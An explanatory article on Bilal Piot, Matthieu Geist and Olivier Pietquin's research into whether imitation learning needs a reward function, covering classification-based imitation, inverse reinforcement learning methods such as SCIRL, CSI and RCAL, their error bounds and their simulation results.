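# Bilal Piot on whether imitation learning needs to estimate a reward function

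## Two ways to learn from an expert: copy the choices or infer the goal

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the apprentice, learns a skill from records of what an expert did in each situation. The expert may be a person or another program. Direct imitation fits a rule that maps situations to the expert's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead fits a reward function, which describes numerically what the expert was trying to achieve, and then looks for behaviour that earns as much of that reward as possible. Control engineers still make this distinction. *Consistent inverse optimal control* (2025) contrasts imitating observed behaviour with inferring the expert's cost function, which is in effect a reward with the sign reversed.

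A directly learned rule is ready for use, but an estimated reward produces behaviour only after someone optimises it, which can be the hardest part of the job. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, therefore asked when the reward is worth estimating at all, a question they said the literature had hardly addressed.

The question arose during Bilal Piot's doctorate (2011 to 2014), which Olivier Pietquin directed and Matthieu Geist co-directed, according to *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine* (2016), the thesis that qualified Geist to supervise research. A follow-up paper, *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014), added information about the environment to direct imitation. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement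 Learning*, the journal paper that formally links the two routes, appeared online in May 2016 and in print in August 2017. Piot, Geist and Pietquin classed direct imitation as "apprenticeship learning" in 2013, but in the journal paper they call it "imitation learning", a phrase that had covered both routes in 2013.

### Rewards, values and the Q-function

Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012) used simulated motorway driving as a test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. The state at each moment consists of the car's position across the road, its speed and the position of the nearest other car. They divided these quantities into coarse steps, which gave 729 states. The driver has five actions: move left, move right, accelerate, slow down or hold the current speed. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A reward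 function R(s,a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. In the simulator, it was positive for speed, negative for leaving the road, more negative for a collision and zero otherwise. The states, actions, dynamics and reward, together with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, make up a Markov decision process (MDP).

A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Its value in a state s is the total reward that it can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk:

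v(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The driving test uses γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Roughly 1/(1−γ) steps matter, which is ten here. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first, even if the policy would have chosen differently, and follows the policy from the next step.

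The difference between a reward and a Q-value matters for everything that follows. Suppose a driver is stuck behind a lorry, the left lane is clear, and the reward is 1 for each step at full speed and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving at full speed forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving left takes one step, which gives no reward, so its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying behind the lorry for one more step and then moving left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Both actions give an immediate reward of 0, so only the Q-function distinguishes them.

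Solving an MDP means finding an optimal policy, one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state. When the dynamics are known and the states are few, policy iteration finds one exactly. It computes the Q-function of the current policy, switches in every state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. When the state space is large or the dynamics are unknown, only approximate methods are available, and they introduce errors.

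The apprentice sees none of the rewards. It has pairs of states and expert actions, and sometimes also the state that came next.

### Direct imitation as classification

With a finite list of actions, copying the expert is a classification problem. The states are the inputs and the expert's actions are the labels, just as a spam filter has messages as inputs and "spam" or "not spam" as labels. The obvious quantity to minimise is the classification error, the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert in a state drawn from the training distribution. Geist points out that a raw count of mistakes is neither convex nor continuous in the quantities to be learned, which makes it awkward to minimise, so practitioners use a smoother criterion instead.

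The one that Piot and colleagues used in 2013 is the large-margin criterion. It works on a score q(s,a) for every state-action pair, and for N recorded pairs (sᵢ,aᵢ) it reads

L(q) = (1/N) Σᵢ { maxₐ [ q(sᵢ,a) + l(sᵢ,a) ] − q(sᵢ,aᵢ) } + λ‖q‖².

The margin l is 0 for a pair that occurs in the demonstrations and 1 for any other. In the lorry example, the expert driver moves left. If moving left scores 3 and the best alternative scores 2.5, the expert's action leads by only half a point. The maximum in the formula is then 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, and the state contributes a penalty of 0.5. The penalty is zero once the lead reaches a full point. Without a margin, even a tiny lead would be enough, and Piot and colleagues note in the 2014 paper that requiring a clear lead improves generalisation to new cases. The term with λ keeps the scores small, since otherwise a classifier with the right ranking could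 meet any margin by scaling up its scores.

Subgradient descent, a downhill search that works even when the formula has kinks, finds the scores. Finally, the policy takes the top-scoring action in each state.

The formula has two limits. If q is a table with one entry per state and action, the λ term leaves the scores at zero in states the expert never visited, so the choice there is arbitrary. Scores built from shared features or many small decision trees avoid this, because training on one state also affects the scores in others. The second limit is harder to remove. The formula doesn't include the state that followed each action, so a pure classifier has no information about where an action leads.

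### Why a reward is hard to pin down

IRL starts from the same records and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is a valid but useless solution, because every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one doesn't help much. Geist observes that infinitely many rewards still qualify, because many transformations of a reward, such as doubling every value, leave the optimal policies unchanged.

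Some of the candidate goals also differ in substance. A driver who moves into the left lane and then travels fast may want speed, or may just like the left lane. If the two always occur together in the records, the records aren't enough to tell which goal the driver has.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue. From the rewards that fit, they picked one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed instead to match the expert's performance. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ lists measurable facts such as speed or being off the road and θ holds their weights. A policy's Q-function is then θ·μ(s,a), where μ(s,a), called the feature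 expectation, is the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in state s. If θ has length 1, the Q-values of two policies differ by at most the distance between their feature expectations, whatever the weights are. An apprentice that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore does about as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, even if it never learns what that reward is.

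This is an elegant way to avoid the ambiguity, but it takes a lot of computation. In each round, the algorithm has to solve an MDP to find the optimal policy for a candidate θ, compute that policy's feature totals, compare them with the expert's and adjust θ. In the motorway test, Klein and colleagues ran the method for 70 rounds with the dynamics known exactly. Many algorithms of this family need the dynamics or at least a simulator, which was a serious obstacle for a group that worked on machines that converse with people. One of its projects concerned when an animated character should laugh, and it is hard to write down a reward for well-timed laughter or to simulate a human partner.

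### SCIRL: inferring a reward with a classifier

A classifier's score ranks the labels for an input, much as a Q-function ranks the actions in a state, and in both cases the decision rule is to take the top one. A Q-value is also a prediction of future reward, tied by the dynamics to the Q-values of later states, while a score only has to put the labels in the right order. But a policy is optimal exactly when it always takes an action that its own Q-function ranks highest. So if a classifier's score could be given the form of the expert's Q-function, a classifier that reproduced the expert's choices would also yield a reward for which those choices are optimal.

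Klein and colleagues, Piot among them, built the algorithm SCIRL (structured classification-based IRL) on this observation. It runs as follows.

1. Choose features φ and assume that the reward is θ·φ, with θ unknown.
2. Estimate the expert's feature expectation μ(s,a) from the demonstrations.
3. Train a classifier on the expert's state-action pairs, with θ·μ(s,a) as its score. The large-margin criterion above will do, with θ as the only thing to learn.
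4. Read off the learned weights θ and output the reward θ·φ.
5. To obtain a policy, solve the MDP for this reward.

Step 3 uses the same classifier as direct imitation, but its inputs are now sums over future steps, which is how the method accounts for the dynamics. The method doesn't have to solve an MDP before step 5, and a single run on 400 recorded transitions took about a hundredth as long as the 70-round method.

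Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Each component of μ is the Q-function the expert would have if that one feature were the reward, so any standard method for evaluating a fixed policy applies. Evaluating one policy is much easier than finding the best one. But step 3 also needs μ for actions that the expert did not take, and recordings of an expert contain no such actions. When no other data is available, Klein and colleagues assume that a wrong action only delays the expert's action by one step, which multiplies the feature totals by γ, as in the lorry example, where waiting a step turned 9 into 8.1.

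The shortcut changes what the classifier learns. Every action the expert rejected in a state receives the same estimate, so it no longer matters which actions those were. The margin condition then only requires θ·μ to be at least 1/(1−γ) along the expert's path, or 10 in the driving test. The weights come to favour features that are common along that path. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical analysis doesn't cover the shortcut, and they defend it with its results on the simulator.

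SCIRL also avoids the zero reward. With θ = 0 all actions tie, so the classifier can only guess. With five actions it would be wrong four times in five, the worst error rate that the authors consider, so training moves away from that solution. But SCIRL does not necessarily recover the expert's actual reward. It cannot distinguish the driver who likes the left lane from the driver who likes speed if their records are the same.

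### The case for each route before 2013

The argument for rewards is as old as IRL itself, which Russell (1998) introduced in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. A task such as driving takes a long table of choices to describe as a policy but only a few lines to describe as a goal. Ng and Russell called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). If rain doubles the braking distance, a copied policy still brakes where the expert braked on a dry road, whereas an apprentice with the reward can solve the MDP again for a wet one. Piot and colleagues accepted this advantage in 2013, but only "if one knew the true reward". That condition is hard to meet because IRL is ambiguous. For example, an apprentice might infer that the expert likes the left lane when the expert actually likes speed, and it would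 then choose the wrong lane whenever the left one is slow.

The advantage of supervised learning is its simplicity. A classifier is quick to train and easy to implement, there is a large and well-understood literature on classification, and training doesn't require solving an MDP. Boosting, which builds a score from many small decision trees, also avoids choosing features by hand, a task that Piot and colleagues counted among the main burdens of IRL. SCIRL removed the repeated optimisation but not the final one. A few years later, Ho and Ermon (2016) still objected in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that learning a reward first and a policy second "is indirect and can be slow".

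The classifier's weakness is that its error measure treats all disagreements with the expert alike, so an unnecessary lane change on an empty road counts as much as a failure to brake. Geist argues that in control the effect of a decision matters more than the decision itself, so lost value is the better measure of an apprentice. A low error rate is reassuring only if it also limits how much value the apprentice can lose.

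## What the theorems show: error bounds and a formal equivalence

A low error rate does limit the loss, although the multiplier is large. Piot and colleagues proved in 2013 that a classifier trained on an expert's choices satisfies, for every reward function R,

E_ν[ v_E(s) − v_C(s) ] ≤ 2·C_ν·‖R‖∞·ε_C / (1−γ)².

Here v_E and v_C are the values of the expert's policy and the classifier's policy, and E_ν averages over states s from the training distribution ν. The classification error is ε_C, and ‖R‖∞ is the largest absolute reward. The coefficient C_ν compares the training states with the states the expert goes on to visit. It equals 1 when the training states come from the expert's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the expert spends in each state. It grows if the expert later reaches states that are rare in the training data.

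The theorem covers every reward because the classifier never uses one. The theorem also doesn't require the expert to be optimal. If the classifier does better than the expert, the left side is negative and the bound holds trivially.

### Why the horizon counts twice

The proof follows the expert's path and compares, at each step, two moments for handing control to the apprentice: now, or after one more expert action. The sum of these differences is exactly the gap in value:

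v_E(s) − v_C(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( Q_C(sₜ,aₜ) − v_C(sₜ) ) ],

where Q_C is the Q-function of the apprentice's policy and the expert generates the states sₜ and actions aₜ. If the apprentice would have chosen the expert's action, the term is zero. If not, the term is at most 2‖R‖∞/(1−γ), because no value can exceed ‖R‖∞/(1−γ) in size. With stationary training states, a disagreement has probability ε_C at every step, and summing over the discounted steps brings in another factor of 1/(1−γ). The argument works with the training error because the sum runs along the expert's path, where the classifier had its data. The apprentice's own path may lead to states that nobody demonstrated.

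With γ = 0.99, the value used in the simulations, and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 20,000·ε_C. All values lie between −100 and 100, so two policies can't differ by more than 200, and the bound is informative only when ε_C is below 1%. In general the threshold is 1−γ, or less than one expected mistake per 1/(1−γ) steps. For the motorway test, where γ = 0.9, the threshold is 10%. With γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 only if the classifier errs in no more than one state in 2,000.

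An invented example shows that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon, as the bound allows. A road has 1,000 stretches. The expert's action leads to a random stretch, and any other action puts the car in a ditch for good. Each step on the road earns 1 and each step in the ditch earns −1. An apprentice that errs on a single stretch has a classification error of 0.1%. With γ = 0.99, it loses about 18 on average, and the bound is 20. On an empty road where every lane is equally fast, an apprentice with the same error rate would lose nothing, but the bound would still be 20.

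The result also improves on an earlier bound by Syed and Schapire for tasks with a fixed number of steps H. Piot and colleagues compare the two informally by treating H as 1/(1−γ). They call their own bound "slightly better", but the difference can be large. With H = 100, an error of 0.1% and an optimal expert, the older bound is about 632, more than three times the largest possible loss.

### What SCIRL's bound measures

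For SCIRL, the method that trains a classifier on estimated feature expectations and reads off a reward R_C, the 2013 paper gives the bound

0 ≤ E[ v*(s) − v_E(s) ] ≤ C_f/(1−γ) · ( 2‖R_C‖∞·ε_C/(1−γ) + ε_Q ).

Under the estimated reward R_C, v* is the best achievable value and v_E is the expert's value. The average is over the expert's stationary distribution. The new term ε_Q reflects errors in the estimated feature expectations. The coefficient C_f resembles C_ν, but it is computed for the policy that is optimal for R_C instead of the expert's, so it can exceed 1 even with stationary training data. If that policy keeps going to a state where the expert spends one step in a thousand, the ratio for that state can approach 1,000.

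Classification error is thus multiplied by the squared horizon in both bounds, but SCIRL's bound also has an extra error term and a worse coefficient. Piot and colleagues inferred that "estimating a reward only adds errors" and that there is no specific theoretical reason to use IRL.

The bounds don't support that inference, because their left sides measure different things. The classifier's bound limits what the apprentice loses under any reward, including the expert's true one, whereas SCIRL's bound limits how far the expert is from optimal under the estimated reward. If the estimated reward is almost exactly 1 whatever the driver does, the expert is very close to optimal, but so is a driver who steers into a ditch, and an apprentice that optimises this reward could learn to do either. Klein and colleagues show that with exact feature expectations and a perfect classifier, the expert's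 policy is the only optimal one for R_C, so the apprentice reproduces it. Without those conditions, their theorem doesn't limit the loss under the true reward.

So only the classifier has a guarantee on the quantity that matters to an imitator. But the lack of a guarantee for SCIRL is not evidence that it performs worse, because an upper bound describes the worst case, and a method with a higher bound can still do better on most problems.

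ε_C also differs between the two formulas, because SCIRL's scores must be weighted sums of feature expectations, while direct imitation's scores are unrestricted. Klein and colleagues point out that the lowest achievable error depends on those features. With the same demonstrations, SCIRL could therefore have a lower error than direct imitation if the features are good, or a higher one if they are poor.

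### Later theory: counting trajectories instead of steps

The 2013 theorem takes the classification error as given. Later researchers, who usually call direct imitation "behaviour cloning", have studied how many demonstrations an apprentice needs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this number need not grow with the length of the task if the range of the total reward stays fixed.

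They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by −log π(a|s) for each recorded action. Summed over a trajectory, this loss differs from the trajectory's negative log-probability only by terms for the dynamics, which are the same for every policy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) explains that minimising the loss therefore selects the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most likely, even though the learner doesn't know the dynamics.

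Suppose that a deterministic expert's policy is one of a million candidates and that the learner picks any candidate that agrees with all of n = 1,000 recorded trajectories. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere on more than 1.7% of trajectories is very unlikely to match all 1,000. A standard calculation, (log 1,000,000 + log 20)/1,000 ≈ 0.017, gives 95% confidence that the chosen policy departs on less than 1.7% of trajectories. The expected loss is then at most 1.7% of the range of the total reward, whether a trajectory has 100 steps or 10,000.

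If each step can earn up to 1, the total reward can reach H, so the loss grows in proportion to H rather than H². This is compatible with the ditch example. A longer trajectory contains more labelled steps, so the same number of trajectories gives a lower error per step, which cancels one of the two horizon factors. Foster and colleagues accept that converting a per-step error into lost value introduces a factor of H², even in MDPs with three states, but their analysis avoids that conversion.

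The improvement depends on the assumptions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarises the known rates for n trajectories and a set Π of candidate policies:

| Setting | Loss grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Separate choice for each state, no shared structure | H²/n |
| Deterministic expert known to be in Π | H·log\|Π\|/n |
| Randomising expert known to be in Π | H·√(log\|Π\|/n) |

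The H²/n rate is tight for its setting. If a policy may use a different rule at every step, log|Π| grows with H, and the bound again depends on the square of the horizon. Copying an expert who randomises also takes more data, since halving the bound requires four times as many trajectories, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert.

When actions are continuous, as with steering angles, a learned action almost never equals the expert's exactly, so the classification error can be 100% even for an excellent driver. The same 2026 paper cites work showing that neither classification error nor logarithmic loss is enough to imitate a deterministic expert in a deterministic system with continuous actions. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) replaces the assumption of a known set of policies with an assumption about the environment, that every policy's Q-function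 is linear in known features.

These results strengthen the theoretical case for direct imitation when the apprentice works in the expert's environment, but they don't cover an apprentice whose environment has changed.

### A reward for every table of scores

In the journal paper, Piot and colleagues redefine the two problems instead of comparing error bounds. Under the new definitions, each solution of one problem corresponds to exactly one solution of the other.

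Whether a policy is optimal depends only on which actions it takes in each state, not how often it takes them. If two lanes are equally good, a driver can use them in any proportion. A set-policy therefore records only a non-empty set of acceptable actions for each state. The expert's set-policy lists the actions the expert sometimes takes, and the optimal set-policy for a reward lists all the optimal actions.

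This gives a stricter definition of IRL. The usual definition only requires the expert's actions to be among the optimal ones, so it allows the zero reward. The exact version requires the expert's actions and the optimal actions to be the same in every state, which excludes the zero reward unless the expert uses every action in every state. A relaxed version only requires that every action optimal for the estimated reward be one the expert takes. If the expert is optimal for the true reward, an apprentice that optimises such an estimate is also optimal for the true reward. SCIRL's error bound does not guarantee this, but the relaxed version assumes complete knowledge of the expert's choices.

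The link between the two problems is the inverse optimal Bellman operator J*. For any table of scores Q, it defines the reward

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows s and a. In words, the reward is the score of an action minus the discounted top score expected in the next state. In the lorry example, moving left has a Q-value of 9 and leads to a state worth 10, so its reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, as it should be.

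J* is a bijection: every reward comes from exactly one table of scores. To see why, move the last term to the other side:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ].

This is the Bellman optimality equation, which defines the optimal Q-function for R. If two tables differ by at most d, substituting them into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd. Since γ is below 1, repeated substitution brings any two tables together, so the equation has only one solution. J* therefore turns a table Q into R exactly when Q is the optimal Q-function for R.

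If a table's top-scoring actions in each state are exactly the expert's, J* maps it to a reward for which exactly those actions are optimal, and every such reward comes from such a table. Finding such a table is a classification problem and finding such a reward is exact IRL, so the two problems are equivalent.

So a classifier already determines a reward. Computing that reward exactly with J* and then solving the MDP for it returns the classifier's scores, and therefore the same policy, so doing this doesn't improve imitation in an unchanged environment. If an IRL method imitates better there, the advantage must come from something else, such as its restrictions on the reward, its extra data about the dynamics or how it generalises from few examples.

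### Algorithms that use the link

Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, had already used this link in an algorithm called CSI. It first trains a classifier on the expert's choices and keeps its scores q. For each recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, it then computes

r = q(s,a) − γ·maxₐ′ q(s′,a′).

Each such number is a noisy sample of the reward, because s′ is only one of the possible next states. A regression on many transitions averages out the noise and extends the reward to state-action pairs that aren't in the data. The transitions should include actions the expert didn't take. If only expert data is available, CSI needs heuristics, as SCIRL does. CSI's error bound has the same form as SCIRL's, with the regression error in place of ε_Q, and it also bounds how far the expert is from optimal under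 the estimated reward.

CSI derives a reward from scores, whereas SCIRL in effect uses J* in the opposite direction. SCIRL needs its reward features chosen in advance, but CSI can use any standard classifier and regression method.

RCAL, the 2014 algorithm of Piot and colleagues, uses the same formula but never outputs a reward. It adds to the large-margin criterion a penalty on the average absolute size of r over the recorded transitions. The penalty favours scores whose implied reward is zero in most places, which is how the classifier uses information about where actions lead. RCAL produces a policy directly, with no MDP to solve afterwards. However, the new criterion isn't convex, so the search may stop at a local optimum.

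More than a decade after CSI, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, split the problem between classification and regression in a similar way. They assume that the expert chooses at random and favours actions with higher Q-values, so the classifier estimates action probabilities instead of margin-based scores. The logarithm of these probabilities is a reward that explains the behaviour. Many other rewards explain it equally well, so the method adopts the convention that, in every state, a chosen weighted average of the rewards over actions is zero. It then finds the one reward that explains the behaviour and satisfies this convention, using about log n rounds of regression for n recorded transitions.

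In a test on an 8 × 8 grid with a correctly specified reward model, the new method's error was less than a tenth of a standard IRL method's. The paper's text and results table give different figures for this test, but both support that comparison. Both methods used the true dynamics, so the test doesn't show how well the new method works when it must learn them.

### Two rewards behind the same behaviour

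A small invented example shows what the equivalence leaves open. There are two states, A and B. The action "stay" keeps the agent in its current state, and "move" takes it to the other one. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert chooses "move" in A and "stay" in B.

One classifier gives each expert action a score of 1 and each other action 0. The best score in either state is 1, so J* subtracts 0.9 from every entry. The resulting reward pays for pressing the right button. Another classifier ranks the actions identically but has different scores, and J* turns them into a reward for being in B:

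| State and action | Button scores | Button reward | Place scores | Place reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, move | 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| A, stay | 0 | −0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| B, move | 0 | −0.9 | 9.1 | 1 |

Both classifiers have an error of zero, and the expert's policy is the only optimal one for either reward.

Now suppose someone swaps the wiring in A, so that "move" keeps the agent there and "stay" takes it to B. Under the button reward, pressing "move" forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, while pressing "stay" and continuing from B is worth −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the apprentice keeps pressing "move" and remains in A. Under the place reward, "stay" is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and "move" is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the apprentice presses "stay" and reaches B.

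If the expert wanted to be in B, only the place reward transfers correctly, but if the expert was following a rule about which button to press, the button reward is the right one. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, and both rewards are valid solutions under J*.

The example also shows how much the equivalence depends on the dynamics. If the apprentice's model wrongly had the wiring in A swapped from the start, applying J* to the place scores would give rewards of 0.9 for "move" and −0.9 for "stay" in A, where both should be 0. A pure classifier can't make this mistake, because it doesn't use the wiring.

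Transfer therefore requires a further assumption about which reward to prefer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, propose a criterion for choosing a policy in the new setting.

The zero-average convention of van der Laan and colleagues also selects a single reward. They show that in the original environment any reward that fits their model gives the correct differences in value between policies, so the choice of reward matters only when something changes, such as the dynamics or the discount factor. But the convention can exclude the true reward. A reward that depends only on the state is the same for every action in that state, so its average over actions is zero only if the reward itself is zero. The convention therefore excludes the place reward, which is 1 in B whatever the agent presses.

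## What the simulations found: when a reward helps

The same demonstrations can fit either a reward for pressing a button or a reward for being in a place, so how useful IRL is may depend on which kind of reward the expert has. In their 2013 simulations, Piot and colleagues gave experts three kinds of reward and compared a classifier with two IRL methods on each. The classifier did best with one kind and IRL with another, although the researchers had read the error bounds as favouring the classifier for all three.

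### The 2013 experiments

The test problems were Garnets, which are randomly generated finite MDPs that don't model any particular task. Each had 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions, and 2 to 5 possible next states for every state-action pair. The generator picks the next states at random and sets their probabilities by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at random points. Cuts at 0.2 and 0.7, for example, give three next states probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The discount factor was 0.99.

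Policy iteration on the true reward produced an optimal expert for each of 100 Garnets. The apprentice learned from one expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. Piot and colleagues drew 100 data sets for each Garnet and each length, so every point on their curves averages 10,000 runs. The score is the share of the expert's value that the apprentice loses, with all starting states weighted equally. A score of 0 means the apprentice does as well as the expert, and a score of 1 means its rewards and penalties cancel out.

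The two IRL methods were SCIRL and Relative Entropy IRL, which Boularias, Kober and Peters published in 2011. Relative Entropy IRL also needs recordings of a random policy, in this case 50 trajectories of 10 steps. It looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest in relative entropy to random behaviour while matching the expert's average feature totals. The solution makes a trajectory more likely the higher a weighted sum of its features, and those weights define the reward. Like SCIRL, it estimates the reward without solving an MDP. Policy iteration then turned each estimated reward into a policy.

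The classifier stored its scores in a table, so its choices in states missing from the demonstrations were only guesses. The 2013 bound puts little weight on such states when the training data follow the expert's path, but the simulation score weights all states equally.

### Three kinds of reward

In the first experiment, every state-action pair had its own reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier did better than both IRL methods as the demonstrations grew longer.

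The second experiment used sparse rewards. At most one state-action pair in fifty had a reward, or no more than 5 pairs in the smallest Garnets and 20 in the largest. The IRL methods did better than in the first experiment, while the classifier did slightly worse, mostly when the demonstrations were short.

In the third experiment, the reward depended only on the state. The IRL methods improved again and clearly beat the classifier, whose results got even worse.

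Piot and colleagues explain the pattern by how informative the reward is. If the immediate reward indicates the right action, the distant future hardly matters, and a mistake does little harm because the next state offers new rewards of the same kind. If the immediate reward is the same for every action, a mistake can put the apprentice on a bad path, and a classifier has no information about paths.

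A rough calculation supports the first half of this explanation. If we treat the values of different states as independent, the immediate reward accounts for about 70% to 90% of the variance in Q-values between actions in the first experiment. When rewards depend only on the state, it accounts for none of that variance, as in the lorry example.

But the three experiments also differ in other ways. IRL had up to 1,000 separate rewards to estimate from at most 500 steps in the first experiment, but at most 100 rewards in the third, so its estimation problem was also easier there. An expert who steers towards a few good states may visit fewer of the others, which would leave the classifier without examples more often. The discount factor was 0.99 throughout; varying it while holding the reward fixed would have isolated the effect of the horizon. Piot and colleagues acknowledge that they have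 no proof of why IRL does better with some forms of reward.

Later work complicates this explanation. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that IRL often does better when it plans with a shorter horizon than the expert's, especially when demonstrations are scarce. They argue that a long horizon encourages overfitting because it makes more policies available to fit the data. The IRL methods of 2013 always planned with a discount factor of 0.99, so some of their weakness with random rewards may have come from that setting. The 2025 theory doesn't extend to IRL's clearest success, because it assumes that one action in each state has a strictly higher immediate reward than the rest. Its guarantee is also loose. If the expert's discount factor is 0.99 and the apprentice plans at 0.9, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 90 times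 the maximum reward from the shorter horizon alone, when no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward.

### Changing the dynamics after training

Piot and colleagues then tested the traditional argument for rewards, that a reward still applies when the environment changes. They made 50 variants of each Garnet, in which every action could still lead to the same states as before but with new probabilities. The classifier kept its old policy, while the IRL methods kept their old reward and used policy iteration to find the best policy for it in each variant. The benchmark was an expert optimal under the new dynamics.

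The most useful comparison is with the original expert's policy, run unchanged in each variant. A perfect copier would learn exactly this policy, so that policy's loss is the best that copying can be expected to achieve. A flawed copy could do better by luck, but the training does not favour errors that happen to help.

When every state-action pair had a random reward, the old policy lost little because the immediate rewards were unchanged, and copying remained the better choice. When rewards were sparse, the old policy lost much more, and the IRL methods beat it once the demonstrations were long enough. They needed less data to do so when rewards depended only on the state. Better classification could not close that gap, because the policy being copied was out of date.

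These perturbations don't change which states can be reached. A blocked road or a rewired button, as in the two-state example, is a larger change.

### What if the apprentice doesn't know the dynamics?

In all these experiments, the IRL methods had the advantage of running policy iteration with the exact transition probabilities, including those of the new environment after a change. The classifier used none. Part of IRL's lead could therefore have come from this knowledge rather than from the reward. Piot and colleagues chose exact planning so that an approximate planner's errors wouldn't obscure the quality of the rewards. That is a sensible way to compare rewards, but it doesn't help someone who has only recordings decide whether to estimate one.

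In their 2014 paper, Piot and colleagues removed the advantage by planning instead with least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which estimates Q-functions from recorded transitions as weighted sums of features. They tested mainly on Highway, the motorway simulator from the SCIRL paper, now with a discount factor of 0.99, and gave the apprentice five expert trajectories.

With expert data alone, LSPI failed to converge and both IRL methods did badly. Piot and colleagues attribute this to a lack of non-expert data. A planner has to compare actions, and the expert data contained only the expert's. When they added 100 random trajectories of 10 steps each, LSPI found good policies and SCIRL performed well.

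IRL doesn't need exact dynamics, at least on this task, but it does need some evidence about actions the expert avoided. Taking a thousand random steps to gather that evidence is easy in a simulator but dangerous on a real motorway.

### RCAL: a classifier that uses transitions

The same paper tested RCAL (reward-regularised classification for apprenticeship learning), the classifier with a penalty on implied rewards, which can use the extra transitions too. Its full criterion is

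J(q) + (λ/N_P) Σⱼ | q(sⱼ,aⱼ) − γ·maxₐ q(s′ⱼ,a) |.

J is the large-margin loss on the expert's choices, without the term used in 2013 to keep the scores small. The second term is λ times the average size of the implied reward over all N_P recorded transitions, the expert's and any others. λ was 0.1, and setting it to 0 leaves a pure classifier.

The penalty spreads information backwards along the transitions. If a recorded step leads to a state with a high-scoring action, the implied reward is small only if the action taken at that step scores about γ times as much. An action can therefore score well in a state the expert never visited if it leads back to states the expert did visit.

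The penalty works best with transitions that aren't the expert's. Suppose the scores are a table and the only data come from a deterministic expert. The loss and the penalty are then both zero if the expert's actions score 0, the alternatives in the same states score −1, and everything else scores 0, so the penalty adds nothing to classification. Random transitions rule out this solution because they show where some of the alternatives lead.

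RCAL builds its scores by boosting. In each round it works out which scores should rise and which should fall:

- The expert's action should score higher, and its strongest rival lower.
- If a transition's implied reward is positive, the action taken should score lower and the best action in the next state higher.
- If the implied reward is negative, the directions are reversed.

RCAL fits a small decision tree to these corrections and adds the tree to the running total, with a step size that shrinks each round.

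Random transitions distort RCAL's penalty. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state whose top score is 10 or to one whose top score is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a score of 4.5 for the action implies an average reward of 0. But each transition gives either −4.5 or 4.5, so the penalty is 4.5. RCAL therefore also discourages scores that vary between the possible next states, even when the implied reward is zero. Piot and colleagues describe their penalty as stricter than one on the reward itself, since a small penalty guarantees a small reward but not the reverse.

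On Highway, RCAL beat the boosted classifier with expert data alone, and by a large margin when the random trajectories were added. With those trajectories, RCAL performed about as well as SCIRL and reached its best level with less expert data. RCAL used 30 trees, while SCIRL used 3,645 features, one for each combination of state and action.

The second test used structured Garnets, which resemble physical systems more closely. Their states are up to 100,000 points on a grid with two to five dimensions, and each action leads to a cluster of neighbouring states. One state in ten has a reward of 1. With expert data alone, RCAL did slightly better than the boosted classifier. The IRL methods did poorly and unevenly because LSPI worked on some small problems but failed on large ones. After the researchers added 100 random trajectories of 10 steps, RCAL clearly outperformed every other method,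 so IRL's recovery on Highway did not fully extend to larger problems.

These results support using the dynamics, but not necessarily estimating a reward as a separate output. The test problems also suited RCAL, whose penalty assumes that most rewards are zero. Piot and colleagues chose sparse rewards for the structured Garnets and describe the Highway reward as "quite sparse". They did not test RCAL on the dense random rewards where plain classification had done best.

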